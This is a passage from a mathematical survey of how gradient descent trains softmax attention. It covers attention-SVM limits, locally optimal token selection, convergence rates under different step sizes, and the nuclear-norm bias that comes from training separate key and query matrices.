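The expansion of the loss nearly proves the result for the regularisation path, the curve of lowest-loss points p̄(R) within radius R. If some query separates the optimal tokens, p̄(R) must select them for large R, because only then does the loss approach its lower limit L*. Among directions that select them, the loss above L* depends mainly on the minimum gap m_it, because the smallest gap gives the largest e^(−Rm). Widening the minimum gap by ε shrinks this term by a factor of e^(εR), which exceeds the effect of any constant in the formula once R is large enough. The best direction is therefore the one with the largest minimum gap, which is the direction of the attention SVM solution.

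Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if each sequence has a unique optimal token and a query can separate these tokens from the rest, p̄(R)/R converges to the globally optimal direction, whatever the other tokens' scores. The result extends to sequences with several optimal tokens and to some nonlinear output layers, as long as exponentially reducing the attention on non-optimal tokens always lowers the loss. The SVM then requires only that one optimal token per sequence beat all the non-optimal ones by at least 1, and it may have several solutions. For example, if the optimal keys are 1 and −1 and the non-optimal key is 0, both p = 1 and p = −1 are solutions, but their midpoint, p = 0, violates the constraints. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the path approaches the set of solutions.

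### One sequence with equally bad alternatives

Gradient descent reaches the same direction from every starting point if there is only one training sequence and all its non-optimal tokens have the same score. The step size must be at most 1/L_p, where L_p bounds the curvature of the loss. Sheen and colleagues make the same assumption about scores in their analysis of gradient flow.

The proof depends on the rate at which the output improves when p moves in a direction q. Let token 1 be optimal with score γ₁, let the others have score γ, and write b_t = q·k_t. The rate is

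(γ₁ − γ) s₁(1 − s₁)(b₁ − b̄),

where b̄ is the average of the other b_t, weighted by their attention. If q is the SVM solution p̂, then b₁ exceeds every other b_t by at least 1, so the rate is positive at every p. The loss therefore has no stationary point at any finite distance. With small steps the loss falls at every step by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², and since it can fall only by a finite amount in total, the gradient must tend to zero. Both statements can hold only if p goes to infinity.

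To see how the direction of p changes, we can compare p̂ with p shortened to the same length. If the two point in different directions, the shortened p has a smallest gap below 1, because p̂ is the only vector of that length whose gaps are all at least 1. When p is long, the tokens with the smallest gap hold almost all the attention that token 1 lacks, so b₁ − b̄ is close to that smallest gap and therefore lower for the shortened p than for p̂. Each step then moves p further along p̂ than along its current direction, so p turns towards p̂.

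With several sequences whose non-optimal tokens score equally, the length of p still goes to infinity because the sum of the positive rates is positive. But the argument about direction no longer works, and its conclusion no longer holds.

### Locally optimal directions

Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate the single-sequence theorem with three tokens whose keys are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1). The last token is optimal, with a score of 1, and the other two score 0.9. Every run they plot turns towards the globally optimal direction. When they lower only the score of the token at (0, 0), from 0.9 to 0, some runs end on the token at (1, 0) instead.

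Call the tokens worst, middle and best:

| Token | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Middle | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| Best | (−0.1, 1) | 1 |

To select the best token, the attention SVM requires

−0.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 (against the worst token) and −1.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 (against the middle one).

The shortest vector that meets the constraint against the worst token is (−0.1, 1)/1.01 ≈ (−0.10, 0.99). Its gap to the middle token is about 1.10, so it meets the other constraint as well and is the solution. To select the middle token, the SVM requires

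p₁ ≥ 1 (against the worst token) and 1.1p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1 (against the best one).

The solution is (1, 0), which has a gap of exactly 1 to the worst token and 1.1 to the best.

The difference between 1 and 1.1 decides what happens along (1, 0). At p = (R, 0), the logits of the worst, middle and best tokens are 0, R and −0.1R. For large R, the worst token has attention of about e^(−R) and the best about e^(−1.1R). The gradient of the output is then approximately

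0.9e^(−R) (1, 0) + 0.1e^(−1.1R) (−1.1, 1).

The e^(−R) term moves attention away from the worst token. It points along (1, 0), because raising the middle token's logit reduces attention on the worst token. The e^(−1.1R) term moves attention towards the best token.

| R | Pull away from the worst token | Pull towards the best token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.100 |
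| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.061 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.001 |

The best token always pulls p upwards, but too weakly to change its limiting direction. Under gradient flow from (10, 0), p₂ rises only to about 0.54 while p₁ goes to infinity. The angle between p and the first axis therefore tends to zero, and the middle token ends up with all the attention. The logistic loss converges to log(1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.341, whereas selecting the best token would reduce it to log(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.313. This failure can't be seen from the loss curve, because the loss falls throughout the run.

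Starting from (10, 2) gives a different result, even though the middle token has more than 99.9% of the attention at both starting points. At (10, 2), the logits of the worst and best tokens are 0 and 1, so the best token has 2.7 times the attention of the worst, compared with 0.37 times at (10, 0). Far from the origin, the ratio that separates the two outcomes is about 0.81, which corresponds to the line p₂ = 0.1p₁ − 0.21. Above this line, the pull towards the best token grows relative to the other pull. After a long plateau, the run leaves the middle token and ends on the best one, as does a run from the origin.

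Given chosen tokens α and the SVM solution p̂(α), call a token a neighbour if its gap to the chosen token is exactly 1. The chosen tokens are locally optimal, and p̂(α) is a locally optimal direction, if each chosen token scores strictly higher than all its neighbours. Tokens with wider gaps may have any score, because their influence decays exponentially faster. The middle token is locally optimal, since its only neighbour is the worst token. Raising a bad token's score can help training find the best token. If the worst token's score rises back to 0.9, the middle token no longer scores higher than its neighbour, so the pull away from that neighbour vanishes and only the pull towards the best token remains.

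The convergence theorem for equally bad alternatives is limited to a single sequence because, with several sequences, one of them can have no neighbours. For example, suppose sequences A and B each have two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0. The better token has key (1, 0) in A and (−2, 1) in B, and both worse tokens have key (0, 0). The globally optimal solution is (1, 3). Selecting the better token in A and the worse one in B gives the constraints p₁ ≥ 1 and 2p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1, with solution (1, 0). The gap in B is then 2, more than the required 1, so the worse token there has no neighbour and counts as locally optimal. Under gradient flow on the linear loss, starting from (5, 0), p₂ rises by less than 0.01 in total and sequence B stays on the worse token for ever. From the origin, the same flow selects both better tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues give a counterexample of the same size, in which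 two starting points lead to two different SVM solutions. Other conditions can guarantee the globally optimal direction for many sequences.

### Why a run stays near a locally optimal direction

The central theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues holds for any number of sequences and does not require equal scores. Let p̂ be the SVM solution for locally optimal tokens. The queries p whose cosine with p̂ is at least 1 − μ and whose length is at least R form a narrow cone with its tip cut off. If μ is small enough and R is large enough, this region contains no stationary point. When gradient descent starts inside it with a step size of at most 1/L_p, the length of p grows to infinity and its direction converges to that of p̂.

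The proof first makes the cone narrow enough that, in each sequence, every p in it gives the chosen token the highest logit, its neighbours the next highest, and all other tokens the lowest, as p̂ does. Since the logits grow with the length of p, the other tokens get exponentially less attention than the neighbours once R is large. The gradient therefore depends almost entirely on the neighbours, which all have lower scores than the chosen token. Moving in any direction within the cone takes attention away from the neighbours and lowers the loss, so the region has no stationary points.

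It remains to show that p turns towards p̂. As in the single-sequence case, if p points elsewhere in the cone, some neighbour has a gap below 1 after p is shortened to the length of p̂. That neighbour accounts for most of the gradient, and p̂ is better than p at suppressing it. For every ε > 0, once p is long enough,

−∇L(p)·p̂/‖p̂‖ ≥ (1 − ε)(−∇L(p)·p/‖p‖).

Each step of gradient descent thus advances p along p̂ by at least 1 − ε times the increase in its length, apart from a correction of order η² ‖∇L‖². The descent lemma bounds the sum of all these corrections by a multiple of the total fall in the loss, which is finite. The same inequality, applied at the start, keeps the iterates inside the cone. Adding up the steps gives

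p(t)·p̂/‖p̂‖ ≥ (1 − ε)‖p(t)‖ − C

for some constant C. Dividing by ‖p(t)‖, which goes to infinity, shows that the cosine is at least 1 − ε in the limit. Since ε can be as small as we like, the direction converges to p̂.

The region where the proof guarantees convergence can be much smaller than the region from which runs actually converge. For the middle token in the three-token example, the proof's formulas give μ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, a cone extending 1.4° to either side of (1, 0), and a starting distance of at least 107. At that distance the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁶, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round every update to zero. Yet gradient flow converges to (1, 0) from (5, 0), and the dividing line approaches an angle of 5.7°. The theorem correctly identifies the limit and the reason for it, but its constants do not show how likely a run is to end there.

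### Are other directions possible?

The cone theorem shows that locally optimal directions attract gradient descent, but it does not rule out other limits. To study those, Tarzanagh and colleagues use a local version of the regularisation path, which consists of the lowest-loss points of length at most R within a cone around some direction q, again with the tip cut off. They assume that the scores within each sequence are distinct and that the keys are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments. If q is not locally optimal, the local path never goes to infinity in the direction q, however narrow the cone.

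The three-token example contains each of the ways in which a direction can fail:

- The direction (1, −0.1) selects the middle token but does not have the largest margin. Tilting it slightly towards (1, 0) widens the smallest gap and gives a lower loss at large R.
- The direction (0, −1) gives the worst and middle tokens equal attention, for an average score of 0.45. A slight tilt to the right gives all the attention to the middle token, with a score of 0.9.
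- The direction (−1, −1.1) is the SVM solution for selecting the worst token. Both other tokens are neighbours with higher scores, so any attention that leaks to them helps. The loss rises towards log 2 ≈ 0.693 as p grows, and the local path stays at the inner edge of the cone.

The only locally optimal directions in this example are therefore (1, 0) and (−0.10, 0.99). Gradient descent still converges to one of these two from many of the directions that the theorem excludes.

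The theorem is about minimisers within a cone, which gradient descent does not compute. To test training itself, the paper reports 1,000 random trials with four sequences of six tokens, in dimensions from 2 to 500. The tokens and v were random unit vectors, and the labels were random signs. The trials used 1,000 steps of normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length. In two dimensions many runs did not saturate, often because no query could separate suitable tokens. In higher dimensions most runs saturated, and p almost always converged to a locally optimal direction. Across the saturated runs, the average correlation between p and the matching SVM direction was 0.997. In fewer than 1% of the problems, a neighbour scored higher than the selected token, usually by a tiny amount. The paper attributes these cases to the limited number of steps. The trials support the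 theory's account of the limiting directions, but because they normalise the gradient, they don't test the fixed-step algorithm in the theorems.

### Where gradient descent and the regularisation path part

Ji and colleagues proved that gradient descent and the regularisation path converge to the same direction for linear classifiers. This does not hold for attention in the three-token example, even with a single training sequence. The regularisation path converges to the direction (−0.10, 0.99), with a limiting loss of 0.313, whereas gradient descent from (10, 0) converges to (1, 0), with a limiting loss of 0.341. Longer training does not remove the difference, because the pull towards the best token becomes relatively weaker as p grows.

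In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh and colleagues note that the ordinary regularisation path cannot reveal the bias towards local directions, and they analyse gradient descent separately. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024), which studies a wider family of algorithms, also works mainly with locally optimal tokens, since these include the globally optimal ones as a special case. Under both the regularisation path and gradient descent, p approaches an attention SVM solution, though possibly for different tokens.

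### A fixed output layer, separable tokens and infinite time

The scores here are constant because v is fixed. Tarzanagh and colleagues fix the output layer partly to avoid a trivial result, since a flexible enough output layer could fit the training data without relying on attention. In practice v changes during training, so a token that is optimal at one point may not be optimal later. But the tendency to concentrate attention does not seem to depend on a fixed output layer. Varre and colleagues found that training the value vectors together with the softmax logits also drives attention towards a few tokens, even when more uniform distributions would give the same output.

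The theory also requires that a query can separate the best token from the others. Suppose the best token has key 0 and two worse tokens have keys −1 and 1, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. For any p, at least one worse token has a logit as high as the best token's. The output is 1/(1 + e^p + e^(−p)), which is highest at p = 0, where each token receives a third of the attention. Gradient descent with small steps converges to that point, so p stays finite and the attention SVM does not describe the result.

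Where the SVM applies, its solution gives the direction of p in the limit of infinitely many steps, and p can approach that direction as slowly as in logistic regression. The SVM correctly predicts the selected token long before it accurately predicts the direction of p, because selecting a token only requires its logit to be well above the others.

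## When is the best token always found, and how fast?

Gradient descent on the attention weights can converge to a locally optimal direction that selects the wrong token. The known guarantees rule this out with assumptions about the dimension, the scores, the starting point or the angles between tokens.

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh and colleagues train the whole matrix W under a fixed linear output layer. Sequence i has its own query z_i, which may be its first token, and token t has the logit x_itᵀWz_i. The attention SVM becomes

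minimise ‖W‖_F subject to (x_i,opt − x_it)ᵀWz_i ≥ 1 for every i and every t ≠ opt,

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of the squared entries. Call the solution Ŵ.

Each sequence i has its own query vector, p_i = Wz_i. A gradient step adds one term g_i z_iᵀ to W for each sequence. If the z_i are orthonormal, the term from sequence i changes only p_i, and training splits into n separate single-sequence problems. If, in addition, the non-optimal tokens within each sequence have equal scores, the single-sequence theorem applies to each problem from any starting point. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, which is one reason a large d helps.

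### Enough dimensions to separate the best tokens

Training can converge to the SVM solution only if one exists. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that one exists for almost every dataset if d ≥ max(T − 1, n). If n ≤ d, the queries of a typical dataset are linearly independent, so for any choice of vectors p_i, some W maps each z_i to p_i. If T − 1 ≤ d, the differences x_i,opt − x_it are also linearly independent for each i, so some p_i has a dot product of 1 with each of them.

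For 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, d = 1,000 is enough to separate the best tokens. Real training sets contain far more sequences than a model has dimensions, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If all labels are +1 and some vector u has a positive dot product with every query, a large enough multiple of vuᵀ separates the best tokens for any number of sequences.

The same argument works for any choice of tokens, so a large dimension makes the wrong selections separable too. Feasibility alone therefore doesn't favour the right selection.

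### A loss without stationary points

Training must also never stall at a finite W. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it doesn't when each sequence has a unique best token and one of two conditions holds: all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have the same score, or all of them are support vectors, meaning that Ŵ gives each a gap of exactly 1. The gradient is then non-zero at every W, and gradient descent with small steps sends ‖W‖_F to infinity from any starting point.

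The previous section derived the case of equal scores. If all tokens are support vectors, moving W along Ŵ raises the logit of the best token relative to the others and leaves the differences among the others unchanged. The average score then rises at the rate

s_opt(γ_opt − γ̄),

which is positive for every finite W, whatever the other tokens' scores.

Assuming equal scores is very restrictive, because two different tokens rarely have the same dot product with v except in artificial data. Tarzanagh and colleagues themselves call the assumption relatively stringent.

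Even together, the two conditions do not determine the direction. The earlier example of two sequences with better tokens at (1, 0) and (−2, 1) satisfies both. Each sequence has only one non-optimal token, so there are no other non-optimal scores for its score to differ from, and the SVM solution (1, 3) makes both gaps exactly 1. But under gradient flow from (5, 0), attention in one sequence stays on the worse token forever.

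### A first step in the right direction

Another condition restricts the start of training, at W = 0, where every token receives attention 1/T. Tarzanagh and colleagues assume that the first update, −∇L(0), already ranks the best token first in every sequence, with all logit gaps at least some ι > 0. They take one very long step in that direction and then continue with ordinary small steps. If every later W keeps the best tokens ahead by at least a fixed fraction of its norm, then W converges to the globally optimal direction.

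A single gradient computation is enough to check the first part. The second part is harder to check because it concerns the whole run. A sufficient condition in the paper's appendix requires every step that starts in the region to widen the smallest gap by a certain amount, which is difficult to verify in advance. The long first step also makes this a modified algorithm.

The condition on the first step is not necessary for training to find the best tokens. In the two-sequence example, the first update from the origin is proportional to (−1, 1), which favours the worse token in the first sequence, but training still ends up selecting the better token in both sequences. Bad directions can also exist when the condition holds. The three-token example satisfies it at the origin, but training from other starting points leads to the middle token.

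### What happens as the dimension grows

To see how often training succeeds without such guarantees, Tarzanagh and colleagues generated 500 random problems, each with five sequences of five tokens, for each of several dimensions d. They checked whether gradient descent converged to the globally optimal direction, to another locally optimal one, or to neither. The share of runs that converged to the globally optimal direction approached 100% as d grew, whether they trained W or separate key and query matrices. The trend was the same when they increased either the number of sequences or the number of tokens per sequence to 10 or 20 and kept the other at five.

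The experiments also measured how often all tokens were support vectors, counting a problem as meeting this condition if the average gap under Ŵ was below 1.1. The condition held less often than training converged globally, so training often finds the best tokens even when the condition fails.

A further experiment examined cases where gradient descent failed to select the best tokens. The margin of a selection is 1/‖W‖_F, where W is its SVM solution. When the best tokens had a small margin, or no W could separate them from the others, gradient descent tended to settle on a selection with a larger margin. It is therefore more likely to miss a best token that is hard to separate than the token's score alone would suggest.

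Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that two geometric conditions together guarantee global convergence for almost all datasets, given a suitable constant step size. The first is that all tokens are support vectors of Ŵ. The second is that, for every selection other than the best tokens, the best token lies exactly on the margin in at least one sequence where the selection is wrong. The wrongly selected token then has a higher-scoring neighbour, so the selection cannot be locally optimal. The two-sequence example violates the second condition because the overlooked token has a gap of 2.

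Orthonormal vectors satisfy both conditions. Suppose the queries are orthonormal and so are the tokens within each sequence. For any selection α, the SVM solution satisfies

Wz_i = x_iα − x̄_i,

where x̄_i is the average token of sequence i. The gap to any other token is (1 − 1/T) + 1/T = 1. Every token is then a neighbour of the selected one, whichever token that is, and only the selection of all the best tokens is locally optimal. This arrangement fits into max(n, T) dimensions.

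Random tokens only approximate it. By analogy with results on ordinary SVMs, Tarzanagh and colleagues expect that independent tokens with no preferred direction will all become support vectors once d is of order (T + n) log(T + n). The second condition is hard to test directly because there are Tⁿ selections, which is 3,125 in the small experiment but 10²⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens.

### Global convergence for nearly orthogonal tokens

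Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, prove global convergence for many sequences without assuming anything about the training path. They use the first token of each sequence as its query and keep the output layer fixed. They still assume that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence score equally, and they add the assumption that tokens from different sequences are nearly orthogonal, though the best tokens of sequences with the same label may point the same way.

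The theorem allows W to start in any direction, but its initial weights must be small enough for each best token to begin with a reasonable share of attention, of order 1/T. This excludes starting points such as (5, 0) in the two-sequence example, where attention in one sequence is already saturated on the wrong token.

The main result is for normalised gradient descent, in which every step has length η. The proof first confines W to a wide cone around Ŵ. Let B be the length of the longest token and Λ = ‖Ŵ‖_F. With equal non-optimal scores, every step has a cosine of at least 1/(2B²Λ) with Ŵ. A sum of such steps has at least the same cosine, so a run that starts at W = 0 cannot leave this cone. The length of W therefore grows linearly, with

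ηt/(4B²Λ) ≤ ‖W(t)‖_F ≤ 2ηt

when B²Λ ≥ ¼.

A wide cone still contains bad directions. To narrow it, Vasudeva and colleagues show that the attention on a best token never falls below its starting value or 1/T, whichever is smaller. There are two cases:

- If the best token has more than 1 − 1/(2T) of the attention, its logit leads every other by at least log(2T − 1). A step of the permitted size cannot use up that lead, so the token keeps at least 1/T.
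- If it has less, the sequence still exerts a pull of at least about 1/(4T) on its own logits. Each of the other n − 1 sequences can exert a pull of up to ¼, but this affects the first sequence only in proportion to the overlap between their tokens. If the overlaps are below about 1/(nT), the sequence's own pull wins and the best token gains attention.

This floor prevents the failure in the two-sequence example, where a sequence whose attention is on the wrong token has almost no gradient left to correct the mistake.

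The rest of the proof follows that of the local theorem, with the lower bound on attention replacing the narrow cone. Once W is long, the gradient comes mostly from the sequences whose SVM constraints W would violate if scaled down to length Λ, because the other sequences have exponentially less attention left to move. For any ε > 0, once W is long enough, each step moves W along Ŵ by at least 1 − ε times the increase in W's length, apart from a small correction. W therefore converges in direction to Ŵ.

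### How fast the direction converges

The theorem of Vasudeva and colleagues bounds the error in direction by

1 − cos(W(t), Ŵ) ≤ C t^(−3/4).

The paper's informal version of the theorem gives the same rate for the distance between the two unit vectors. But that distance is the square root of 2(1 − cos), so the theorem gives only t^(−3/8) for it, and the paper's proof of the saturation rate uses this slower rate. At this slower rate, halving the angle would take about six times as many steps.

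Convergence is probably faster than the exponent implies. The proof bounds each step's progress along Ŵ only once the length of W reaches order (1/ε) log(1/ε), and it replaces the logarithm with a cube root to simplify the sum. Keeping the logarithm improves the bound on 1 − cos to order (log t)²/t.

Because the length of W grows linearly, the logit gaps do too, and attention saturates exponentially fast. After an initial period, each best token has attention of at least

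1/(1 + (T − 1) exp(−ηt/(8B²Λ²))).

With a constant step size, the attention on the worse token in a two-token sequence falls only like 1/t after t steps, because the gradient shrinks as that attention does.

Saturation shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and normalising restores its length. In the two-token example with a gap of 10 in favour of the wrong token, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes about 220,000 steps to return to equal attention, while normalised steps of length 0.1 take 100. In the two-sequence example whose SVM solution lies at 26.6°, gradient flow reaches an angle of 27.7° at time 10¹², while normalised steps of length 0.1 reach that angle in just over 310 steps.

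Normalising the gradient does not change which token attention selects if the steps are small. It multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number, so the weights follow the same path at a different speed. A sequence saturated on the wrong token remains at a disadvantage because its share of the total gradient is still small.

Under the same assumptions on the data and starting point, Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with a small constant step size converges globally. Their bound depends on the length of W and gives no explicit rate in t.

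Their other fast method, the Polyak step size, is

η_t = (L(W) − L*)/(2‖∇L(W)‖²),

where L* is the loss when each best token has all the attention. As attention saturates on the best tokens, the remaining loss and the gradient shrink together, so the length of the step stays roughly constant. In the two-token example with a linear loss the length is 1/(2σ(p)), which tends to ½ as p grows. At p = −10, however, it is about 11,000, an enormous jump.

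In practice, Vasudeva and colleagues cap η_t, and once it reaches the cap, the method is ordinary gradient descent. Their convergence rate for Polyak steps holds only while the attention on every best token stays below a fixed level, so the rate doesn't cover the limit. On synthetic data, normalised gradient descent was much faster than ordinary gradient descent, and Polyak steps were faster still.

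### The cost of the assumptions

Near-orthogonality requires each token's squared length to be at least 4ΥnT times its overlap with tokens from other sequences, except where best tokens are allowed to align. The constant Υ depends on the scores and equals e ≈ 2.7 if best tokens score 1 and all others 0. With that value, n = 1,000 sequences of T = 100 tokens require overlaps below about one millionth of the squared length. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, so they meet the condition only if √d is at least of order nT.

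Vasudeva and colleagues confirm this scaling in a Gaussian example. The best token in each sequence is one of two orthogonal signal vectors, with or without added noise, and the label determines which vector it is. All other tokens are pure noise. The assumptions hold with high probability if d is of order n²T², up to logarithmic factors, and the signal is strong enough.

| Property for random tokens | Order of d | 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens | Status |
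|---|---|---|---|
| The attention SVM has a solution | max(T − 1, n) | 1,000 | Proved |
| All tokens are support vectors | (T + n) log(T + n) | 7,700 | Expected |
| Tokens are orthogonal enough for global convergence | n²T² | 10¹⁰ | Proved for the Gaussian example |

The last two rows ignore constants. Real token vectors have far fewer than 10¹⁰ dimensions, but random data use more dimensions than necessary to make overlaps small. Exactly orthogonal tokens need only nT = 100,000. Repeated words are a more basic problem for language. If "the" has the same vector in two sequences and is the best token in neither, the overlap between its two occurrences equals its squared length, so the assumption fails in any dimension.

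The guaranteed rate is also very pessimistic. For 1,000 sequences of 100 orthonormal tokens with scores of 1 and 0, the formulas give a useful bound on the cosine only after more than 3.7 × 10¹⁰ steps. Yet when training starts from W = 0, the first gradient already points exactly along Ŵ, by symmetry. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that training can avoid the bad directions than as a forecast of training time.

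### Normalised steps in BERT

Vasudeva and colleagues compared the step-size rules by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained language model, on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch, two adaptive versions of it (normalised and Polyak), and Adam. Both adaptive versions trained much faster than plain SGD and came close to Adam. Both also trained faster than plain SGD on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

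These results fit the idea that normalisation counteracts saturation, but they do not isolate that effect, because BERT has many layers and small gradients can have other causes. On vision datasets, normalised SGD was slower than plain SGD, and Adam had no clear advantage. The benefit therefore depends on something about the task or data that the single-layer theory does not include.

### Other routes to a global guarantee

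Several later results use different assumptions. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studies a model whose token vectors also change during training. It proves that any limiting direction of gradient flow is a maximum-margin direction that selects all the important tokens, whereas the local theorems did not rule out other limits. The proof that irrelevant tokens are excluded also assumes that the selection without them has a larger margin than every other selection. This agrees with the experiments above, in which training tended to reach selections with large margins.

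Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, studies training on fresh data at every step, where some tokens contain a hidden signal direction and the rest are Gaussian noise. The query always has length 1, and training maximises the expected squared length of the attention output, without labels. Truong proves that the query converges to either the signal direction or its opposite. In the opposite case, the informative tokens get less attention than the noise. Because the query's length is fixed, it never saturates the softmax in the way the SVM theory describes.

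Another approach is to add trainable parameters until the loss becomes easy to minimise. According to Goel and colleagues, earlier work on shallow transformers used this overparameterisation to prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the excess loss by a multiple of the squared gradient. Gradient descent then reaches the lowest loss quickly. No such inequality holds when only the softmax weights are trained. In the two-token example, the excess loss is 1 − σ(p) and the squared gradient is σ(p)²(1 − σ(p))², so their ratio is unbounded. We also cannot infer from a guarantee of low loss which token attention selects.

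*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) increases the number of attention heads instead of the dimension. In the limit of infinitely many heads, it treats their parameters as a probability distribution. If the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space and the gradient flow converges to a finite limit, that limit is a global minimum. The result doesn't apply when the attention weights grow to infinity, as they do in the SVM theory.

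## How do separate key and query matrices and the choice of optimiser change the solution?

The guarantees above are for training the key-query matrix W directly. Transformers train its two factors, K and Q, usually with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Neither change affects which functions the layer can compute, as long as K and Q have enough columns, but both can affect which solution training reaches. The attention SVM keeps the same constraints but minimises a different norm.

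### Why two factors lead to the nuclear norm

As in the previous section, W = KQᵀ and token t has the logit x_tᵀWz, where z is the query. K and Q each have d rows and m columns. Many pairs of factors give the same W, some larger than others. For single numbers, ½(k² + q²) is at least |kq|, with equality when k and q have the same size. For matrices, the smallest possible value is the nuclear norm ‖W‖_*, the sum of the singular values:

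min ½(‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F²) over all K and Q with KQᵀ = W equals ‖W‖_*.

To prove this, write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. The factors K = UΣ^(1/2) and Q = VΣ^(1/2) each have a squared norm equal to the sum of the singular values, so they attain the value ‖W‖_*. No other factors do better, because

‖W‖_* = trace(UᵀKQᵀV) ≤ ‖K‖_F ‖Q‖_F ≤ ½(‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F²).

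The constraint ‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F² ≤ 2R allows exactly the matrices W with nuclear norm at most R and rank at most m.

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh and colleagues used this fact to find the regularisation path for separate factors. If some W separates the optimal tokens from the others, the path for W itself converges to the direction of the SVM solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. With a limit on the squared norms of K and Q, the direction of KQᵀ instead approaches the solutions of

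minimise ‖W‖_* subject to (x_i,opt − x_it)ᵀWz_i ≥ 1 for every i and every t ≠ opt, and rank W ≤ m.

The reason is the same as for a single query. When R is large, the best W within the limit is the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

Minimising the nuclear norm favours low rank because this norm sums the singular values themselves, whereas the squared Frobenius norm sums their squares. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the nuclear norm but only 0.0001 to the squared Frobenius norm. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore tends to remove many small singular values that minimising the Frobenius norm would leave in place.

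### A two-by-two example

Take two sequences with queries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best token is (1, 0) in the first sequence and (1, 1) in the second, and the only other token in each is (0, 0). The constraints are then

W₁₁ ≥ 1 and W₁₂ + W₂₂ ≥ 1.

The Frobenius solution splits the second requirement evenly between W₁₂ and W₂₂ and leaves W₂₁ at zero, since no constraint mentions it.

To find the nuclear solution, try matrices of rank one that meet both constraints exactly. They have rows (1, a) and (b, ab) with a = 1/(1 + b), and their nuclear norm is √((1 + a²)(1 + b²)). This is smallest at b ≈ 0.309, where a ≈ 0.764. Matrices of rank two cannot do better. Every W that meets the constraints satisfies

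0.8315 W₁₁ + 0.4856 (W₁₂ + W₂₂) ≥ 1.317.

The left-hand side is the dot product of W with a matrix whose largest singular value is 1, so it never exceeds ‖W‖_*.

| | Frobenius solution | Nuclear solution |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.764) |
| Second row | (0, 0.5) | (0.309, 0.236) |
| Singular values | 1.144 and 0.437 | 1.317 and 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.225 | 1.317 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.581 | 1.317 |

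Each solution is smaller than the other in the norm it minimises, and their directions differ by 21.6°. The nuclear-norm solution has a non-zero W₂₁ because this makes its second row a multiple of the first.

Suppose we limit ½(‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F²) to at most 10. Scaled up to this limit, the nuclear solution gives both sequences a logit gap of 7.59. The Frobenius solution gives them a gap of 6.32 and puts about 3.6 times as much attention on the wrong tokens.

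A matrix with the smallest nuclear norm does not always have the lowest rank. If the second best token is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the constraints become W₁₁ ≥ 1 and W₂₂ ≥ 1. The identity matrix, which has rank two, and the matrix of all ones, which has rank one, then both attain the smallest nuclear norm of 2. The theorem does not determine which of them the path approaches. Minimising the Frobenius norm instead gives the identity.

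### Gradient flow on K and Q

Showing that training K and Q leads to the nuclear norm solution requires analysing training itself, not only the regularisation path. In Tarzanagh and colleagues' plots for two sequences, gradient descent moved towards the Frobenius norm solution when training W and towards the nuclear norm solution when training K and Q. Sheen and colleagues proved a similar result for gradient flow starting from diagonal K and Q.

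Let K and Q be diagonal with entries k_j and q_j, so that W has diagonal entries β_j = k_j q_j. The nuclear norm of W is then the sum of the |β_j|, and minimising it favours solutions with many zeros. Suppose one sequence has query (1, 1), best token (2, 1) and other token (0, 0). The constraint is 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm is (0.5, 0), while the one with the smallest Euclidean length is (0.4, 0.2).

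Write g_j for the downhill slope of the loss with respect to β_j. Training β directly gives dβ_j/dt = g_j. If k_j and q_j are trained instead, the chain rule gives

dβ_j/dt = g_j (k_j² + q_j²),

so an entry that has already grown also grows faster. Start with β_j = 0 and k_j² + q_j² = 2ω² for both entries, and let G_j be the integral of g_j over time. The exact solution is

β_j = ω² sinh(2G_j).

In the example, G₂ is always half of G₁, so training β directly keeps the ratio β₂/β₁ at 1/2. With separate key and query factors, the ratio is 1/(2 cosh G₁), which tends to zero as G₁ grows, so β approaches the direction of the sparse solution (0.5, 0).

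The starting size affects how soon this happens. When the logit gap reaches 10, β is about (4.92, 0.16) if ω = 0.1, but (4.34, 1.31) if ω = 1. From then on, β₂/β₁ is roughly ω/√(2β₁). β₁ grows only about as fast as log t, so a run of realistic length can end far from the limit.

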